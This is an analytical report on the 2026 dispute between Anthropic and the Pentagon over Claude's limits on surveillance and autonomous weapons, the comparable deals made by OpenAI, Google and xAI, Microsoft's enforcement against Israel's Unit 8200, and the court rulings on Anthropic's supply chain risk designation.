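The rest of the memo shows why Hegseth saw usage policies as an obstacle. He wanted soldiers to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the chance that a model won't do what people intend.

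Because so little law covers military AI, an "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon most of the discretion that a future statute might take away, even though the clause sounds like a promise to obey the law.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

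According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He later cited this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, the offer was terrible. An officer with minutes to act will not phone a software company, and the suggestion made the Pentagon's worst fear about suppliers look realistic.

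### The question about Venezuela

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon got much worse after the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation itself, though Axios could not confirm what the model did.

According to the government, an Anthropic executive contacted an executive at Palantir, a defense software company that offers Claude inside its products, and asked whether the military had used Claude in the raid. A senior official told Axios that the Anthropic executive asked in a way that implied disapproval, because people had been shot. A Pentagon official told Fox News that the Palantir executive was alarmed enough to report the conversation.

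Anthropic denied this. A spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The Wall Street Journal's account falls somewhere in between. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* cites the Journal as reporting that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir after the raid how the military had deployed the model.

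Michael described what appears to be the same episode in a court declaration. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's morality or legality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. In an internal memo, Michael wrote that the contract terms "clearly permitted" the use. The episode therefore involved neither usage limit, and the officials objected to the question.

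### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

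Amodei refused on February 26 in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose a different supplier. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

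At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding under procurement law that lets an agency exclude a supplier's product on security grounds. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

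The formal letter, dated March 3, had a much smaller legal effect, keeping Anthropic out of procurements involving national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In his supporting memo, Michael argued that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it engaged in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei again about the contract language, writing "I think we are very close here".

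Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. It won in the district court in August but lost a parallel case in a federal appeals court in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

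### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI finished its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of the ban. The next day it published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where an existing rule, which can be the Pentagon's own policy, requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so this restriction adds very little to existing rules.

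The surveillance terms are stronger. When OpenAI added the ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, it also got the Pentagon to accept that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. Agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so this limit could go further than existing law. But the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as adding nothing to existing law. The word "intentionally" could also weaken the ban, because an analyst who targets foreigners and collects data on thousands of Americans in the process could say that the surveillance of Americans was not deliberate. One former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

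OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that the National Security Agency and similar agencies would need a new agreement to use the system. The contract language that OpenAI published does not include this commitment, and Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said he didn't believe it was in the contract. His view deserves somewhat less weight because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

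OpenAI argues that the contract locks in the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on contract law. The published wording supports them. It cites only one rule by date, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to law and policy without a date. Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive, so the Pentagon and OpenAI could easily end up disagreeing about whether the old rules still apply.

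OpenAI's technical arrangements may be better than Anthropic's. OpenAI says it runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, updates the filters as it sees fit, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's findings suggest that Anthropic did rely mainly on them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Outsiders can't settle the argument because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract before releasing it.

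OpenAI also relies on cloud deployment to rule out autonomous weapons, saying these would need a model running on the device. That is true of a drone with a jammed radio, but the argument is much less convincing for software that assigns targets to many drones from a command center, where some analysts expect the important decisions to move.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause in the released documents requiring special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to that version of the contract. OpenAI says the clause came from a draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.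 The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI, but as of September 8 it had not produced the version it says is correct. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but outsiders have little way to verify it.

Google signed in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the deal allows all lawful use. The contract is classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes, so the details come from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Under the reported wording, the system should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Tom's Hardware quotes another term that denies Google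 any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Less is known about xAI than about the other companies. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that xAI had signed a contract to bring its model, Grok, into classified systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company accepted terms similar to Google's. The government had not released the classified contract by September.

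| Company | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Company's technical control | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | None over a deployed model | Redacted 2025 agreement and court records |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Runs its own filters in the cloud, by its own account | Excerpts and a redacted contract |
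| Google | Reportedly should not be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly the same condition | Reportedly must adjust filters on request | Press reports about the classified deal |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Redacted 2025 agreement |

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained that he had given Congress no details beyond the standard of "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic.

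### What each limit added to the law

The surveillance limit went further, barring the Pentagon from using Claude for some surveillance even where it was legal. Amodei's example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

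OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's limit should not have blocked anything the department planned to do. The Pentagon's best argument against the limit is that its scope was unclear. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said that there was considerable gray area about what counted, and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. This objection has some merit. Running one suspect's purchased phone records through Claude is surveillance but not mass surveillance. Doing the same for everyone who was near a military base on a given night is harder to classify, and somebody would have to decide whether the limit applied.

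Directive 3000.09 allowed officials to approve, after a review, a weapon that used Claude to pick its own targets. Anthropic's weapons limit prohibited that use of Claude regardless of who approved it.

The ban on fully autonomous weapons was narrower than it sounds. Amodei defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which may not include a gun like Phalanx with a sailor standing by to stop it. The ban also didn't cover software that suggests targets to a person. The Wall Street Journal reported that after Hegseth banned Claude, US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, the two limits had not yet held up the military's use of his models. If so, they would mainly have affected what the Pentagon did next.

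### The argument over a supplier's veto

Hegseth and Trump argued on democratic grounds that Americans elect a commander in chief and that "unelected tech executives," in Hegseth's words, should not determine the fate of the armed forces. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that military planners also worried they might build an operation around a product and then learn halfway through that they could no longer use it.

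The court found that Anthropic had no power to switch off a model in the middle of a battle. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before it goes into use. Anthropic's leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model. This matters to a department that wants every new release within 30 days, but it isn't a veto over operations. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI the same day, even though OpenAI seems to have kept more power to block a use than Anthropic ever had, if OpenAI's description of its safety filters is accurate.

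The democratic argument also depends on elected officials having made the choice. Trump, who is elected, backed Hegseth, but Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI to analyze purchased data on Americans in bulk, or whether a language model may select targets. Until it does, an "any lawful use" clause leaves those decisions to the executive branch. The argument is therefore a good reason for Congress to legislate, which is Rozenshtein's position, but a weaker reason to let the defense secretary decide alone.

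Democratic control of the military justifies the Pentagon in taking its business elsewhere, but it does not require the government to punish a company for declining a sale. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows where its product fails, so the military shouldn't demand to use it beyond the limits the manufacturer sets. Dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's position. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* describes their concern that governments are deploying AI faster than legal and ethical rules can develop.

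This argument works well for weapons, but only until models become reliable enough, and Amodei concedes that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to defense. It works less well for surveillance, because Claude might be excellent at assembling a file on every American, and the main objection to letting it do so is moral. Anthropic is entitled to make that objection, but it can't claim special expertise in moral questions.

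Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that she would rather have independent assessments. Anthropic's warning is unusually credible because it put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. A lab that assures the Pentagon its model is safe enough deserves much less trust.

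The freedom to decline a sale lets the company act on its conscience, but it protects the public only if the alternatives are worse or other companies decline too. In February an official admitted that rival models were "just behind" Claude for specialized government work, and by May eight other companies had signed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says people's privacy should not depend on companies' choices. The record supports this, since people who rely on a company's usage policy for protection cannot know how long it will last. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until two years ago, and Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance the following year. Anthropic kept two limits after giving up most of the others.

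Statutes are therefore needed, and in the meantime company limits are better than nothing. The foundation seems to agree, since it filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### The five questions for a supplier's limits

Anthropic's executives wrote the two limits, and they answer to the company's directors and shareholders. As of April 2026, Google and Amazon's cloud business each owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic, and both were about to sign Pentagon deals that did not include Anthropic's limits. Voters elected neither these people nor Michael.

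Outsiders learned the details only because journalists sued for the contracts and Anthropic sued the government. Neither lawsuit would help anyone discover a breach, because even Anthropic could not see the military's prompts.

Enforcement was just as weak. Anthropic could complain, try to end the arrangement or withhold future models. OpenAI likewise says its remedy is to terminate its contract if the government breaks the terms. If the military had used Claude to spy on an American, that person would not have been a party to the contract and would probably have had no claim under it.

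The Pentagon abandoned the limits about five months after first demanding changes, and spent most of that time negotiating. Hegseth's memo applies to every new AI contract, but a future secretary could withdraw it with another memo.

Anthropic's limits applied only to its own models, wherever the Pentagon or its contractors used them. They did not cover Grok or Gemini, software the military writes itself, or products that police departments buy from other companies.

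## Google and Microsoft: usage policies rewritten and enforced

Anthropic refused to drop its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Google and Microsoft have also set limits on military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance, then withdrew the promise in 2025. Microsoft has kept its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. In 2025 it enforced the ban against a unit of the Israeli military, after journalists reported the breach.

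### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage for targeting. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the following month. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on June 7, Pichai published AI principles, according to AP.

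Google's principles listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. The two that mattered most for military customers were weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google described the principles as "concrete standards", but the wording left a lot of room for interpretation. A lawyer could have argued that the main purpose of Maven's software was to sort images, since somebody else decided whether to strike. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

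Unlike Anthropic's usage policy, Google's pledge restricted only the company that wrote it, and no customer or citizen could hold Google to it by contract. A later version of the list ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

### How the pledge ended

Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises. In the post, *Responsible AI*, senior vice president James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

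The new text of Google's *AI Principles* promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2018 Google ruled out AI weapons regardless of human supervision, but since 2025 it can build them if it considers the oversight appropriate. The word "appropriate" is about as flexible here as it is in Directive 3000.09.

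The argument about democracies has some force for weapons, since democratic armies will use AI whether or not Google supplies it. But it is a poor reason for dropping the surveillance limit, because a democracy that leads on human rights should have been able to accept a ban only on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google's military business has grown since then. The Next Web reported that Google's Gemini models were available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems before the classified deal of April 2026. But in February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. Google's internal review can therefore stop a weapons project even without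 the pledge. However, the public learned of the withdrawal two months later, from a Bloomberg report, and Google has no obligation to make the same decision next time.

More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the classified deal. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on April 27, the day of the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that the company defended the deal the next day, saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security.

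The protest was smaller than the one in 2018, which Fortune treats as a sign that employees have lost power. The missing pledge may also have hurt the protesters, because by 2026 they could no longer accuse Google of breaking the kind of rule that protesters had to persuade it to adopt in 2018.

Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who called the deal's limits aspirational, had tried to stop it from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he recounts that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in. He wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it, but he says Google never evaluated it. He also lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner reports that after Google signed the deal, Hassabis insisted its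 AI principles "haven't changed". Google (2026) states in its annual report on responsible AI that it updated them in 2025, so Hassabis may have meant that their spirit hasn't changed.

Turner anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his framework. It probably would have, given what it had just done to Anthropic. But a refusal by a second major AI company would have left the department with fewer leading models to choose from, and Google never tested how much that mattered to the Pentagon.

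The resignations have continued. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, a decision that had become "unavoidable". In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. The Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, supplies cloud and AI tools to the Israeli military and weapons manufacturers. It predates the 2025 revision, so the pledge had not prevented it. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites BBC reporting that other staff had left or were preparing to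 leave. As of late October, Google had not changed course.

### The calls on Microsoft's servers

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Their account, published in +972 Magazine as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, is based on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked company documents.

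Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped the unit build a separate area inside Azure, where it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 Microsoft held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

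Microsoft said it had not known. Its spokesperson said the work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data at all, but Microsoft's findings later contradicted this.

### Two reviews of one customer

Microsoft had already investigated once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and that the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms.

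The August report led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical consultants. On September 25, 50 days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

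Microsoft cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud work with other providers. It could presumably have opened the files on Azure, but Smith (2025) explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

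This restraint left open what was in the files and how the military used them, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out. But a cloud company that searched its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would itself be an alarming surveillance power. Hospitals and law firms on Azure have good reason to want the promise kept.

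The second review used the same kinds of records as the first, but it succeeded. The main difference was that The Guardian had supplied what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations", so the lawyers knew which unit and country to look at. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Some people at Microsoft may have known earlier. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that staff at the Israeli subsidiary could easily guess what a spy agency was storing when it ran out of space for audio files. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* that senior people at the company worried some of those employees had not been open with headquarters. Several of the employees had served in Unit 8200 or were reservists in it.

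Microsoft was also under pressure to act from investors and workers. In July, sixty investors with $80 million in shares had demanded that it review how it monitors customers who misuse AI. Workers had interrupted Nadella's speech at the annual conference and protested at its headquarters. The investors held only a tiny share of Microsoft, so the embarrassment probably mattered more than the money.

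### What the cutoff changed

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the calls before Microsoft acted. According to sources in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story carried by the Irish Examiner, the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data went.

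Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, still selling it software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It also still helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reported that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had reason to play down its effect, but the timing of the data transfer makes the claim believable.

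The effects inside Microsoft were larger. The head of its Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 after the company investigated the unit's defense work. Several managers from its governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the running of the office. Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4. In its five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises stricter checks before national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, periodic policy reviews, better guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The summary does not mention the departures. The anonymous channel is probably the most useful of these steps, because employees may have known things that headquarters did not.

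The Israeli business newspaper Globes, as cited in The Decoder, reported that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. It has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google, which agreed under Nimbus to build data centers in Israel, partly to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Microsoft's enforcement may have helped push the ministry toward suppliers that outsiders will find harder to question.

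### When a company will enforce its policy

A usage policy stops a government only if the supplier can learn of a breach, is willing to lose the business, and is hard to replace. Unit 8200's archive shows how a policy can fail because the supplier is easy to replace, even after the supplier has acted.

Microsoft learned of the breach because intelligence officers talked to reporters and somebody leaked documents. This is an unreliable way to find out, and it would be even less reliable on the Pentagon's classified networks, where a source risks prison. Anthropic could not see how the military used its deployed model. Monitoring by the supplier would help, but armed forces have obvious reasons not to let a company watch their operations.

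A company's willingness to restrict military use of its products depends on what it stands to lose. Microsoft had estimated in 2023 that the Unit 8200 partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, but it could cut off a few subscriptions and keep its larger relationship with Israel's defense ministry. Google could afford to lose the Maven contract in 2018. In 2026 a refusal might have shut it out of the classified market entirely, and it had just seen the Pentagon try to punish Anthropic for refusing.

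Cloud storage is easy to replace. One source told +972 Magazine that it would have been much cheaper for Unit 8200 to buy its own servers. A leading AI model is harder to replace, which should give its maker more leverage. But that dependence also gives a government a reason to coerce the company, as Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic showed. Under contracts that follow Trump's June 2026 memorandum, a company could not cut off the Pentagon the way Microsoft cut off Unit 8200.

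The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has urged Google and Amazon to follow Microsoft, but EFF reports that Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information. Competitors have little reason to agree voluntarily on a common rule, since each gains from the others' refusals. A statute would bind all of them and the government.

### The five questions for Google and Microsoft

Executives wrote both companies' rules. Google's employees forced the company to make its 2018 pledge, which is more influence than the public has had on most interim rules, but they had no vote when Google withdrew it.

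The policies are public, but there is less public information about breaches. Microsoft published a summary of its inquiry but not the full findings, and Access Now's *Microsoft, come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* complains that the company has not disclosed which services it suspended, which are still running or what safeguards it added.

Only Microsoft could enforce its terms, and its remedy was to switch off a service, which did nothing for Palestinians whose calls were in the archive. European data protection law may offer more to people outside the contract. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has filed a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. In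 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

Google changed its usage policy by editing a web page. Microsoft has kept the wording of its policy, but its executives decide when to investigate customers and how much of their service to switch off.

Microsoft says its ban on mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country, which gives it a wider reach than any American rule on the subject. The ban does not cover software on a customer's own servers or data on a competitor's cloud. The public does not know whether Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with the Pentagon keeps the ban.

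## The court rulings on Anthropic's supply chain risk designation

Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, 2026, a district judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems. Both rulings appeared to be in force as of early December.

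### Two statutes, two courts

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011. The national security law site Lawfare reports that this followed a foreign intelligence service's use of malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which measures he considered.

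The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agency heads can use it too. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "manipulate" its design or operation, and does not mention an adversary. According to Lawfare, a company has 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion to challenge it, and only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear the case. Challenges under Section 3252 start in a district court.

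Hegseth made both determinations on March 3, relying largely on the same short memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The two courts therefore applied different legal tests to nearly identical facts.

### The first orders, in March and April

Judge Rita Lin of the district court issued the first ruling, a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. She said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means.

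On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In the *Order* (2026), Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, and decided that the balance favored the government.

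That comparison overstates what a pause would have done. The Pentagon could still have stopped buying Claude, as Lin had spelled out two weeks earlier, so judges would not have been managing its purchases. After the April order, defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported, while Lin's injunction kept the rest of the government open to Anthropic.

### Why the district court found retaliation

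The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case in August without a trial because neither side disputed the essential facts. Judge Lin considered the free speech claim first. A company that claims retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

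Government lawyers argued that negotiating a contract is not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should go with AI, and that the Supreme Court has recognized that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern.

Lin mostly quoted the officials to establish their motive. Hegseth's post of February 27 accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the things that had raised the risk. Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before the formal process began, which Lin thought made little sense unless he wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

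The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But its lawyers had written in another filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing on February 27 would not have prevented the designation, and Anthropic's refusal to sign can't fully explain it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years, and that nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

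The government has more leeway to restrict the speech of its own employees and contractors than that of other people. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. The State Department and the housing finance regulator had also dropped Claude, and Hegseth's order covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military. Lin added that the government would have lost even with the extra leeway. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

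### Notice, sabotage and a rushed memo

The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work, which together counted as a protected interest. It learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

The lack of notice mattered because Michael's central claim in the memo, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, was wrong. The company could have quickly corrected him, and the government later stopped defending the claim. Lin pointed out that the D.C. Circuit requires notice even for groups that the State Department wants to list as foreign terrorist organizations, unless the government shows a specific need to skip it. Nine days before her ruling, the D.C. Circuit had applied that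 requirement to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies.

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining basis for the designation was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

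The designation process was also flawed. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed the less intrusive measures he was supposed to consider. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while still negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

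The reasons given for the designation also changed in court. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", a legal ground for striking down an agency decision that lacks a reasoned basis.

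By then, the government had admitted that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but he had never withdrawn it.

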